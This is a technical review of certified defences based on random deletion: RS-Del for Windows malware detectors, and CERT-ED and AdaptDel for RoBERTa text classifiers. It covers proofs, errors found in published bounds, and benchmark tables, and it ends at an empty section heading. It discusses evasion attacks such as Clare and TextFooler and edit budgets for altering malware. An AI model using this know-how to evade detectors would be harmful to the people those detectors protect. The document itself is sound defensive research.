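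The direction also depends on which file the detector certifies. So far the certificate has been for the original malicious file and has covered changes the attacker might make later. A detector in use sees only the file that arrives, which may already be altered. A certificate for that file guarantees that every possible original within the radius would have received the same label. Suppose the detector labels an arriving file benign with μ = 0.99. If an attacker made the file by inserting up to 780 bytes into another program, the detector would have labelled that program benign too, so if the label is wrong, the insertions did not cause the error. Here the published edit labels match the attacker's actions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the method to text, defines the threat this way, counting edits from the original text to the altered text that the classifier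 receives.

Mixing the two conventions can lead to a false guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use the deletion bounds in a scheme that certifies an input with one model run instead of thousands. The scheme calibrates a quick test on a sample of ordinary inputs and limits how often the test wrongly approves an altered one. They note that insertions and deletions undo each other, but their formulas for single types of edit mix up the two directions. Their lower bound for insertions is the one for an attacker who deletes.

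A small example shows that it fails for insertions. The base classifier labels every message spam unless it contains the word "refund", so a message without that word has μ = 1. If the attacker adds the word once, only the copies that lose it are labeled spam. Their share is p_del, but the formula for insertions gives 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate their test against inserted words with formulas from this set. As printed, those formulas protect against deleted words instead.

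### Different thresholds for malicious and benign

Attackers rarely want a benign file to look malicious, so a detector can trade some certified radius on benign files for more on malicious ones. RS-Del does this by giving each class a threshold, subtracting it from the class's vote share and choosing the class with the highest result. With two classes whose thresholds add up to one, RS-Del labels a file malicious if its malicious vote share exceeds the malicious threshold. The value of ν is then that threshold for the malicious label and one minus that threshold for the benign label.

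The largest possible radius for each class follows from setting μ = 1. At p_del = 0.995 the values are:

| Malicious threshold | Largest radius, malicious label | Largest radius, benign label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 138 |
| 25% | 276 | 57 |
| 10% | 459 | 21 |
| 5% | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 918 | 2 |

At a threshold of 5%, an attacker has to get about 95% of the copies classified as benign, not just half. But one malicious vote in twenty is enough to raise an alarm, so a base classifier that often mislabels fragments of benign programs would produce many false alarms. Huang and colleagues compensate by making the base classifier stricter about what it calls malicious, until the smoothed detector again raises false alarms on 0.5% of benign files. The stricter classifier also casts fewer malicious votes on real malware, so lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% raised the median radius for malicious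 files only from 578 to 582, even though the maximum possible radius rose from 597 to 918.

One row of the published table can also be wrong at low thresholds. For an attacker who may insert and delete but not substitute, it gives the same formula as for an attacker who only inserts. With ν = 0.05 and μ = 0.6, that formula gives 495 edits, but deletions alone can break the guarantee after 172. The correct radius is the smaller of the insertion-only and deletion-only radii. It matches the published one only when μ + ν is at least 1, which is always true at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. The radius for edits of any kind, 159 in this example, is correct at every threshold.

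For text classifiers with more than two classes, Huang and colleagues' *CERT-ED* uses a runner-up rule much like the one for ablation. After r substitutions, the winner loses at most 1 − p^r of the vote and the runner-up gains at most the same amount. If μ₁ is the lower bound for the winner and μ₂ the upper bound for the runner-up, the winner stays ahead as long as p^r > 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2. When μ₁ is 60%, μ₂ is 5% and p_del is 0.95, the majority rule certifies two word substitutions and the runner-up rule certifies six.

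### Deleting whole instructions

Nothing in the proof requires the elements of the sequence to be single bytes. Huang and colleagues also test a version that first runs the file through Ghidra, a program that converts machine code into readable instructions. Each instruction becomes one element, and each byte outside the code remains an element of its own. RS-Del then deletes or keeps whole instructions. Their example begins with three instructions that take up six bytes:

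```
55            push ebp
8B EC         mov ebp, esp
83 EC 5C      sub esp, 5Ch
```

Deleting single bytes can leave 55 83 EC, in which the third instruction, 83 EC 5C, has lost its last byte. Deleting by instruction keeps or removes all three bytes together, so the base classifier never receives part of an instruction.

The radius then counts changed elements. Replacing the third instruction with another of the same length is one edit instead of up to three. An instruction for these processors has at most 15 bytes, so a radius of 134 could cover at most about 2,000 bytes of changed code. For header fields and data outside the code, one edit is still one byte.

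Huang and colleagues argue that this guarantee is arguably stronger, because the same number covers more bytes. That is true of an attacker who works with whole instructions. It doesn't hold for every change to the bytes, since instructions vary in length and altering one byte can shift the boundaries of the next few. Overwriting 55 with B8 turns the six bytes into two different instructions:

```
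B8 8B EC 83 EC      mov eax, EC83EC8Bh
5C                  pop esp
```

The original had three instructions and the altered version has two, with none in common, so the attacker's one-byte change counts as three edits. A radius of 134 instructions therefore does not guarantee that the label is safe against 134 overwritten bytes. An attacker might also confuse the disassembler about where the code begins, which could change many elements at once. The certificate still holds for the sequence of elements, but translating it into bytes requires knowing how Ghidra will divide the altered file.

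### The standard argument and where the bound is loose

Many smoothing certificates rely on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. Given an original file, an altered file and the vote share μ, the lemma identifies the exact worst-case base classifier, the one that gives the altered file the fewest malicious votes among all classifiers with the same μ. This classifier ranks all reduced copies by how much more likely the original is to produce them than the altered file is. It then labels copies malicious from the top of the list until their total probability under the original reaches μ.

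This works well if the ranking is simple, as it is for ablation. Copies that hide every changed position are equally likely from both files, and every other copy can come from only one of them. For deletion, the likelihood of a copy depends on how many ways it can be produced. The sequence 00 00 00 00 7A produces the copy 00 00 in six ways and the copy 00 7A in four. If the attacker inserts another 00, the two counts grow by different ratios, to ten and five. Ranking the copies would require counting the ways to produce each one, then repeating the calculation for every file within the radius.

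Huang and colleagues conclude that this approach "seems insurmountable" for edit distance and settle for a lower bound that may be loose. *AdaptDel* (2025), a later method that varies the deletion rate with input length, gives a similar reason for the difficulty, noting that computing edit distance is itself a discrete optimisation problem.

No formula that uses only μ, p_del and r can improve the bound for substitutions. Suppose a file has r bytes with the value 01 and is otherwise all 00, and an attacker changes every 01 to 02. A base classifier could label every copy with a 01 malicious and every copy with a 02 benign. The malicious share would then fall by exactly 1 − p_del^r, the drop used in the proof. A larger radius would require a certificate that also uses the contents of the file or some knowledge of the base classifier.

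For many files the worst case is much milder than the bound, because the proof pairs copies by position and ignores other ways in which their contents can match. Suppose a file of four zero bytes has μ = 15/16 at p_del = 0.5, and an attacker inserts a fifth zero. The bound guarantees a malicious share of only 0.5 × 15/16, about 0.47, which is less than a majority. But the copies differ only in how many zeros they contain. The worst base classifier with this μ labels copies of up to three zeros malicious and longer ones benign, so the malicious share of the altered file is still 26/32, or about 0.81. The bound is lower because the proof allows for every copy that keeps the new zero being labeled benign, even if the copy has lost an old zero and is identical to a copy of the original.

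Real programs contain many repeated values and runs of padding, so they should produce many such matches too. There are more than 10^135 ways to keep 50 bytes of a 10,000-byte file, but only about 10^120 different 50-byte sequences, so on average some 10^15 choices of positions give the same sequence. It is hard to say how much an exact analysis of these matches would increase the certified radius, since an attacker would choose edits that produce as few matches as possible.

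Huang and colleagues suggest that their certificates are close to tight in practice, at least for substitutions, because the ablation certificate is provably tight and deletion did better than ablation in their experiments. This comparison only shows that deletion is competitive with ablation. It doesn't measure the gap between the deletion bound and the true worst case for the same file, which they say they don't know how to compute efficiently.

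## RS-Del on Windows malware: the edit budgets it certified

The first version of the RS-Del paper, titled *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Huang, Bauer and colleagues, 2023), dealt only with malware. The experiments compare plain MalConv with two detectors built on it, one using random deletion and the other using Levine and Feizi's ablation. Program files vary in length, so Huang and colleagues made the ablation detector keep a fixed fraction of each file instead of a fixed number of bytes.

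The RS-Del paper uses two datasets. Sleipnir2 has about 69,500 files. Its malicious files come from VirusShare, a public malware repository, and its benign files from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages installed. VTFeed has about 278,000 files, sampled over two weeks in 2020 from the live feed of VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus products. A VTFeed file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as benign if none did. The dataset leaves out everything in between, which probably removes the files that are hardest to classify.

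The researchers tested VTFeed at only two deletion rates because its terms of use kept the dataset off their computing cluster. All results below at deletion rates of 99.5% or more are for Sleipnir2. In all the certification experiments, they adjusted the base network's threshold on the test files until the detector raised false alarms on 0.5% of the benign ones. Because they used the test files for this, the accuracies may be slightly too high for every detector.

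### The deletion rate sets the budget

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (plain MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 | 0.005% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% |
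| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | none (plain MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 0.012% |

Each radius is a number of byte edits, in any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With two classes, the largest possible radius, which a unanimous vote (μ = 1) would certify, is log 0.5 / log p_del, rounded down.

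In six of the eight smoothed settings, the median equals this ceiling. At a 99.5% deletion rate it is one byte lower, which sampling error alone explains. At 99.9% it is four bytes lower, which corresponds to about three or four dissenting votes out of 4,000. The vote on a typical file is therefore almost unanimous at every rate, and the deletion rate determines how many edits can be certified. A better base classifier could bring more files close to the ceiling but could hardly raise the median.

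The ceiling on the edit budget is about 0.69 divided by the share of bytes each copy keeps, so halving that share doubles the ceiling. The radii and their shares of file size imply a median Sleipnir2 file of roughly 250 KB. At that size, each copy keeps about 2,500 bytes at a 99% deletion rate, 1,250 at 99.5% and 250 at 99.9%. Certifying 10,000 edits would require copies of about 17 bytes.

Accuracy on Sleipnir2 stays within about 2.5 points of plain MalConv up to a deletion rate of 99.5%, then drops by almost 13 points at 99.9%. Some of that drop may come from the 500-byte minimum for training copies. At 99.9% deletion, copies of any file under 500,000 bytes average less than 500 bytes, so the minimum affects most test files. The experiments do not separate this effect from the loss of information.

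At a 99.9% deletion rate, the detector mislabels or abstains on about one file in six. The median certified radius is still close to its maximum, because votes for a wrong label can also be nearly unanimous.

At a fixed deletion rate, the largest edit budget RS-Del can certify is the same for a 20 KB program and a 2 MB one, although the larger file could lose a greater share of its bytes and still leave enough to classify. *AdaptDel* adjusts the deletion rate for this reason, but its experiments are on text.

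### Why so few bytes are enough, and where they are not

Surprisingly, a network can recognise malware from one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector still has access to almost all of the file because it combines 1,000 copies. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, however, a given byte has only a 63% chance of appearing in at least one copy. The base classifier also labels each copy separately, so it can never combine bytes from different copies.

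They also suggest that these datasets may be easy to classify. Some signals, such as file size or how often each byte value occurs, survive heavy deletion, and others appear in so many places that at least one occurrence is likely to remain. Sleipnir2 may be especially easy because its malicious and benign files come from different sources. A classifier could use any systematic difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to malicious behavior.

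The VTFeed results are consistent with this explanation. VTFeed's benign and malicious files come from the same feed, and smoothing reduces accuracy much more there than on Sleipnir2. At a deletion rate of 99%, clean accuracy is 98.1% on Sleipnir2 and 86.9% on VTFeed, even though VTFeed files are about twice as large and so leave the classifier longer copies. In their discussion, Huang and colleagues report a loss of no more than 7% on VTFeed, which matches the result at a 97% rate, but the loss at 99% is 12 points.

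The best-known result, 137 bytes for a loss of 2.4 points of accuracy, used a deletion rate of 99.5%, and there is no VTFeed run at that rate. If the trend from 97% to 99% continued, the loss on VTFeed would be larger than 12 points.

### 137 bytes in proportion

With a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del has a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits on Sleipnir2. To be certified at that radius, a file needs at least 97.4% of the votes to go to one label. About 5% of the test files are labeled correctly but fall below that threshold. Certified accuracy is zero at 138 edits.

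The ablation detector reached 78% at 128 substitutions. Deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius when both methods hid the same fraction of the file. The two bounds are nearly identical for files this long, so the gap must come from the networks' votes. Huang and colleagues found that the network trained on masked files learned more slowly and ended with a higher training loss.

For a typical file, 137 bytes is about 0.06% of the content. The share ranges from 0 to 9% across the test set and is highest for the smallest files. This budget covers a complete rewrite of the 64-byte DOS header, but not the smallest gap an attacker can open between two sections of a program with 512-byte alignment, because the gap has to be a multiple of 512 bytes. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), who propose a competing defence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware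 Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, argue that 128 bytes is insufficient because the strongest attacks usually change thousands.

Huang and colleagues also judge the size of their certificates against YARA rules, which analysts use to search files for known strings and byte patterns. They ran a set of rules from the security company Nextron Systems on a sample of VTFeed programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. They infer that an attacker could evade most rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes, which their certificates cover "in some instances".

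The inference about YARA is reasonable and may even understate the problem, since changing one byte of a required string can be enough to break a match. A file may match several rules, though, and the attacker would then have to break all of them. But the 128 bytes measure how much of a file a handwritten rule depends on. Misleading a neural network is a different task, which an attacker can attempt by adding thousands of bytes that no rule checks.

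The figure does support the narrower claim that, if a smoothed detector ran alongside YARA, small edits meant to get past the rules would not change the detector's label on a file with a large enough certified radius. Even this claim has no direct support, because the rule matches come from VTFeed, where the highest deletion rate tested allows certificates of at most 68 edits, while the 128-byte certificates come from Sleipnir2.

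### A larger budget for malicious files

Lowering the vote threshold for the malicious label had these effects on Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5%:

| Votes needed for the malicious label | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 0 |

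The share of missed malware hardly changes, and the false alarm rate stays at about 0.5%. For malicious files, a 5% threshold therefore gives most of the edit budget of a 99.9% deletion rate without the loss of accuracy. At thresholds below 1%, this budget shrinks again.

The larger radius does not help someone who receives an unknown file that the detector labels benign. At the 5% threshold, the certificate for that label can cover at most 10 edits, so more than 10 edits could have turned a detectable malicious program into this file.

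### Deleting whole instructions

When RS-Del deletes whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, the results on Sleipnir2 are almost the same. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, clean accuracy is 96.8% and the median radius is again 137, now counted in instructions and non-code bytes. The difference is larger at 99.9%, where accuracy is 86.1% with instruction deletion and 83.7% with byte deletion, and abstentions fall from 3.4% with byte deletion to 0.2% with instruction deletion.

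A radius counted in instructions can cover more bytes than an equal radius counted in bytes, but the two seem to be the same budget for most of a typical file. The median radius is 0.0589% of the instruction sequence and 0.0555% of the byte sequence, which implies that grouping bytes into instructions shortened the typical file by only about 6%. If half the file were code, with instructions of three or four bytes, the sequence would be about a third shorter. Most elements must still be single bytes, either because code makes up a small part of these files or because Ghidra, the disassembler, did not recognise all of it.

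### What certification costs

Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. Huang and colleagues give the total time for each test set, from which the time per file follows:

| Test set | Detector | Total time | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 (13,904 files) | plain MalConv | 5 minutes | 0.02 s |
| Sleipnir2 | byte deletion, 95% | 65 hours | 17 s |
| Sleipnir2 | instruction deletion, 95% | 140 hours | 36 s |
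| Sleipnir2 | ablation, 95% | 210 hours | 54 s |
| VTFeed (27,832 files) | plain MalConv | 4 minutes | 0.01 s |
| VTFeed | byte deletion, 97% | 500 hours | 65 s |

The tests on Sleipnir2 and VTFeed ran on different machines, so times are comparable only within each test set. Byte deletion takes about 780 times as long as plain MalConv on Sleipnir2 and 7,500 times as long on VTFeed.

Most of this time goes into making the copies. In a separate test on a 1 MB file at a 99% deletion rate, deleting the bytes for 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and classifying all the copies took 0.04 seconds on a graphics card. Ablation took 15.6 seconds to make the copies and 0.35 seconds to classify them, since a masked copy is as long as the original file. Huang and colleagues describe their code as unoptimised and expect that running the deletions in parallel or on the graphics card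 would speed it up.

The number of copies could also be reduced. A detector that only has to label a file can stop after the first 1,000, and a typical file needs fewer than 4,000 even for the radius. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, 1,000 unanimous copies are enough to certify 137 edits, the same as with 4,000, and 100 are enough to certify 126. Larger samples help mainly with files that get a divided vote.

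### Deletion on other networks and newer programs

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 Windows malware detectors, is the closest thing to an independent check from 2025 or 2026. The team trained all the detectors on the same set of about 600,000 programs, dated 2017 or earlier. The detectors include four neural networks, each in a plain version, one with random deletion and one with random masking. The four are MalConv, BBDnn, which reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and AvastStyleConv and NGramConv, which read about 500 KB.

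The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Ponte and colleagues report speed as e^(−t), where t is the average number of seconds per file without a graphics card. The last two columns show this score converted back into seconds.

| Network | F1, plain | F1, deletion | F1, masking | Seconds, plain | Seconds, deletion |
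|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

Deletion did better than masking on all four networks, which supports the finding that networks learn more easily from shortened files than from masked ones. MalConv's training times also support this, at 2.9 hours with deletion, 19.5 hours on whole files and 146 hours with masking.

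The comparison with the plain networks is less clear, because the F1 scores in the table may reflect different false alarm rates. Ponte and colleagues set each plain network to raise false alarms on 1% of benign files but left the smoothed ones at a simple majority vote, because they feared that tuning would interfere with the certificates. With RS-Del, however, a developer can make the base classifier stricter and keep the guarantee, as Huang and colleagues did.

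Ponte and colleagues did not compute certified radii, because using about 4,000 copies per file would have taken too long. They used 100 copies and cut each file to the length that the network reads, since longer inputs did not fit in their graphics card's memory. Cutting files this way would not have weakened a certificate. A byte inserted near the start pushes the last byte past the cutoff, so the cut file gains one byte and loses another, and the deletion bound for that pair of edits is the same as for one substitution. They do not state the deletion rate, which is needed to calculate even the largest radius that their detectors could have certified.

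They also tested the detectors on programs dated from 2019 to 2022, years after the training data. The F1 scores of the four deletion versions fell to between 0.53 and 0.63. Without deletion, BBDnn scored 0.67 and NGramConv 0.70, both higher than any of the deletion versions. MalConv scored 0.52 without deletion and 0.53 with it. A detector with scores this low would certify many wrong answers on newer programs.

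## Deletion smoothing for text: CERT-ED and AdaptDel

Random deletion works on programs partly because a typical file is long enough to keep thousands of bytes at a deletion rate of 99%. The average item in AG News has 38 words, and at the same rate 68% of its reduced copies contain no words. The base classifier has to give every empty copy the same label, whatever the item's topic. Huang and colleagues, who adapted random deletion to text in CERT-ED, measured a clean accuracy of 25% at this rate, the same as guessing among the dataset's four topics.

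A single edit can also matter more in text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning and change the correct label. A classifier that labels both versions correctly cannot be certified as robust to that edit.

CERT-ED splits a text at its spaces and deletes whole words, so one edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. A space typed into the middle of a word counts as two edits, because it replaces one word and inserts another. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, fine-tuned on texts with words deleted. The proof is the same as for program files, and uses the runner-up rule for tasks with more than two classes.

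### How many words CERT-ED certifies

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on AG News, IMDB (film reviews labeled positive or negative), SpamAssassin (emails labeled spam or not), and LUN and SatNews (two collections for detecting unreliable news). They sampled as many copies per text as per program. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the median certified radius in words.

| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
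|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |
| Largest possible radius | – | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

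On malware, the median radius stays at or next to its ceiling up to a deletion rate of 99.5%. On text, it reaches the ceiling only on SpamAssassin and LUN, and only at deletion rates up to 90%. At higher rates the votes are too divided, so a better base classifier could increase the certified radius on text, but could hardly increase it on the Sleipnir2 malware dataset.

IMDB reviews are about as long as SpamAssassin emails but have much smaller radii. A median radius of two at 90% deletion means that the lower bound on the winning label's vote share is only 69% to 77% for a typical review, compared with at least 97% for a typical email. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective, whereas the signs of fake news tend to be spread over the whole article. At a deletion rate of 90%, a particular adjective survives in only one copy in ten, and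 in the other nine the network has to guess from the remaining words.

### Counting neighbours instead of edits

The main competitor is RanMASK, which masks words instead of deleting them. With the same RoBERTa model and 90% of the words deleted or masked, the two methods have the same median radius on IMDB, SpamAssassin and LUN. CERT-ED's median radius is one word larger on SatNews, and RanMASK's is one word larger on AG News. CERT-ED is more accurate on every dataset except AG News. In a short text, masks preserve useful information about its length and the gaps between the remaining words. In a long text, the network has to process hundreds of mask symbols, and at a 95% masking rate RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, which is chance level.

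RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions, while CERT-ED's covers edits of any kind, so equal radii do not give equal guarantees. To compare the two, Huang and colleagues count the texts that each certificate covers, which they call its certified cardinality. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, the size of RoBERTa's, a 38-word text has about 1.9 million neighbours at one substitution and 3.9 million at one edit of any kind. The count is exact for RanMASK, but for CERT-ED it is a lower bound that is too small by about a factor of ten. The researchers report base-10 logarithms because the counts are so large.

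On this measure, CERT-ED leads on four of the five datasets, and on SatNews it covers up to 10^10 times as many texts as RanMASK at the same certified accuracy. Each additional edit multiplies the count by roughly a million to ten million, so a factor of 10^10 amounts to only one or two more edited words.

The count also rises little when a certificate covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. At a radius of six, the edit neighbourhood of a typical email is about 60 times as large as its substitution neighbourhood, because each of the six edits can be an insertion or a substitution. That is less than two orders of magnitude, and under the lower bound used for CERT-ED the factor is only seven or eight. But the difference is large for an attacker, who can take a text outside RanMASK's certificate by adding one word at the start. An earlier framework, TextCRS, covers some insertions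 and deletions, but Huang and colleagues calculate that it certifies no edits for texts of more than two words.

### Tests against text attacks

Clare, an attack that inserts and replaces words, added two words to a spam email and made an unprotected model accept it. CERT-ED labels the altered email spam with a certified radius of three edits, so it must give the original, which is two edits away, the same label.

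Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset. Each decision used 100 copies and a deletion or masking rate of 90%. Clare and BAE-I can add words, BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words with similar ones, and DeepWordBug changes letters inside words. The table shows how many IMDB reviews each classifier still labeled correctly.

| Attack | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
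|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| Clare | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| BAE-I | 28.1% | 81.9% | 71.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 9.2% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| TextFooler | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% |

CERT-ED beat RanMASK on all five datasets against the three attacks that only replace or misspell words. Against the two attacks that add words, it did worse on IMDB and AG News, even though its certificate covers added words and RanMASK's doesn't. The researchers attribute this to the ten-minute limit on each attack, with a timeout counted as a success for the defence. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast, so an attacker can try more variants in that time. On AG News, Clare made 8,891 queries on average against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either method timed out, so the Clare scores there don't measure robustness.

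A later test supports this explanation. *AdaptDel*, by the same four researchers, limited every attack to 3,000 queries and allowed it two hours. On 200 IMDB reviews, CERT-ED classified 67.5% correctly under Clare and RanMASK 68.0%. Under BAE-I, CERT-ED scored 69.0% and RanMASK 68.0%. The earlier gap had shrunk to at most one point, although a sample of 200 could hide a difference of several points. Both methods also scored far lower under Clare than before, which suggests that many of the earlier attacks had run out of time.

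### A deletion rate that depends on length

A developer who uses one deletion rate for all texts has to compromise. At 90%, a 40-word message keeps four words, which may be too few, while a 1,000-word article keeps 100, probably far more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel sets a minimum rate and raises it for long texts:

```
rate(n) = max( p_min , 1 − k/n )
```

Here n is the length of the text in words, and k is the average number of words kept in each copy of a long text. AdaptDel sets k so that a text of average length gets the minimum deletion rate. For IMDB with a minimum of 90%, k is 23. A review of up to 230 words then gets a rate of 90%, one of 460 words gets 95%, and one of 1,000 words gets 97.7%. For the 1,000-word review, raising the rate from 90% to 97.7% raises the ceiling on the radius from 6 words to about 29.

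The difficulty is that an attacker who adds or removes a word now changes the deletion rate as well. Suppose each copy keeps four words on average, so that a 40-word text has a rate of 90%. With one word inserted, the text has 41 words and a rate of 90.24%. In the fixed-rate proof, every copy made from the 40 shared words is exactly 0.9 times as likely to come from the altered text as from the original. Here the factor depends on how many words the copy keeps:

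| Words in the copy | Fixed rate | Length-dependent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Long copies become rarer and short ones more common. If the winning label gets its votes mainly from long copies, it loses more than the fixed-rate formula allows for. If it has 95% of the vote on the original, the formula guarantees 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 after one insertion. But the winning label would have only 0.853 if the base classifier gave another label to all the empty copies, about half of the one-word copies and every copy that contains the new word. The error is small here, but a certificate that ignores it is no longer a proof, and more insertions move the two rates further apart.

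### Finding the worst base classifier

*AdaptDel* fixes this by working out the worst base classifier explicitly for each kind of neighbour. Some copies contain only words shared by the original and altered texts, and each of these has one probability under the original text and another under the altered text. If the original text's deletion rate is p and the attacker removes or replaces d + s of its words, the vote on the original guarantees that the winning copies in this group have a total probability of at least μ − 1 + p^(d+s) under the original text. The worst classifier reaches that total with the copies whose probability under the altered text is lowest relative to their probability under the original.

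This is a knapsack problem, in which the task is to fill a bag to a required weight with the least total value. The weight of a copy is its probability under the original text, and its value is its probability under the altered one. Knapsack problems are hard in general, but this one is easy because all copies with the same number of words have the same weight and the same value, and the ratio of value to weight rises or falls steadily with the number of words. The copies can therefore be grouped by length and added one group at a time, starting with the group that has the lowest ratio of value to weight.

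The calculation takes the longest copies first if the attacker has lengthened the text, as in the example, and the shortest first if the attacker has shortened it. Usually only part of the last group fits, and the calculation rounds the number of copies down. This leaves the bag slightly underfilled, so the result is a valid lower bound, though perhaps not the best one. A matching calculation gives an upper bound for the runner-up. With a constant deletion rate, the procedure reduces to the fixed-rate formula, apart from a rounding term that is typically below 10^−7.

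The bound depends on the altered text only through its length and the number of shared words, and the numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions determine both. So for six edits, the certifier checks 28 combinations, such as three insertions, one deletion and two substitutions, instead of more than 10^38 texts. It raises the radius one edit at a time until the winner's lower bound no longer exceeds the runner-up's upper bound for some combination, then returns the previous radius. Computing the radius takes less than 5% of the total running time, and running the model takes the rest.

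The algorithm printed in the paper returns the radius at which the check failed, which is one too large. The published results cannot come from that version. With a minimum deletion rate of 50%, the reported mean radius on IMDB is 0.34. The classifier labels 95% of reviews correctly, and the printed algorithm would give nearly all of those a radius of at least 1.

### Calibrating the rate for each length

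The formula for the rate assumes that all long texts need about the same number of kept words. AdaptDel+ instead sorts the training texts into bins by length, from 4 bins for SpamAssassin to 17 for Yelp, a collection of reviews with five possible ratings. For each bin, it searches for the number of kept words that gives the largest certified radius while certified accuracy stays above a floor, set at 75% for three datasets and 40% for Yelp. The search uses up to 200 texts per bin and far fewer copies than a real certificate. Since the best rates are unknown before training, the researchers train the base classifier on copies with random deletion rates between 70% and 99% and do not retrain it afterwards.

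Texts near a bin boundary may get small radii because the best number of kept words can jump there. Suppose it doubled from 5 to 10 at a boundary of 230 words. Adding one word to a 229-word email would then double the expected length of its copies, and in the worst case the guaranteed share would drop from 99% to roughly 60%. The certificate stays valid because the check over combinations takes the jump into account.

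### Thirty orders of magnitude

The table gives clean accuracy and mean certified radius on the four test sets, where a misclassified text counts as radius zero. CERT-ED uses a fixed deletion rate of 90%, and AdaptDel uses a minimum rate of 90%.

| Dataset | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
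| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel raises the mean radius by between 14% and 32% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The median text's radius barely changes, because that text is shorter than average and keeps the minimum deletion rate. Most of the benefit goes to the longest quarter of the texts. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but changes it little on the two sentiment tasks. None of the methods certifies the median Yelp review.

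The main claim in *AdaptDel* is that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. On SpamAssassin, the logarithm of the count rises from 38.7 for CERT-ED to 72.7 for AdaptDel+, which corresponds to an increase in the median edit radius from 6 words to about 11. On LUN, the count rises by 29 orders of magnitude, which also adds about five words to the radius.

Much of that gain comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do. In the earlier experiments on SpamAssassin, CERT-ED at 95% deletion had a median radius of 10, a logarithm of 67.0 and an accuracy of 97.8%. The median radius of AdaptDel+ is therefore only about one word larger than that of the best simple alternative, and its accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Results on LUN are similar, with a gain of 5.5 orders of magnitude and a loss of one point of accuracy. On SpamAssassin, CERT-ED at 99% deletion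 beats the 90% version by 114 orders of magnitude, but its accuracy of 84% is too low for a practical spam filter.

The better argument for a length-dependent deletion rate is that it gives long texts a larger certified radius without harming short ones. On AG News, a fixed rate of 95% lowers accuracy by four points compared with 90% and certifies no more words.

### Cheaper approval through a proxy

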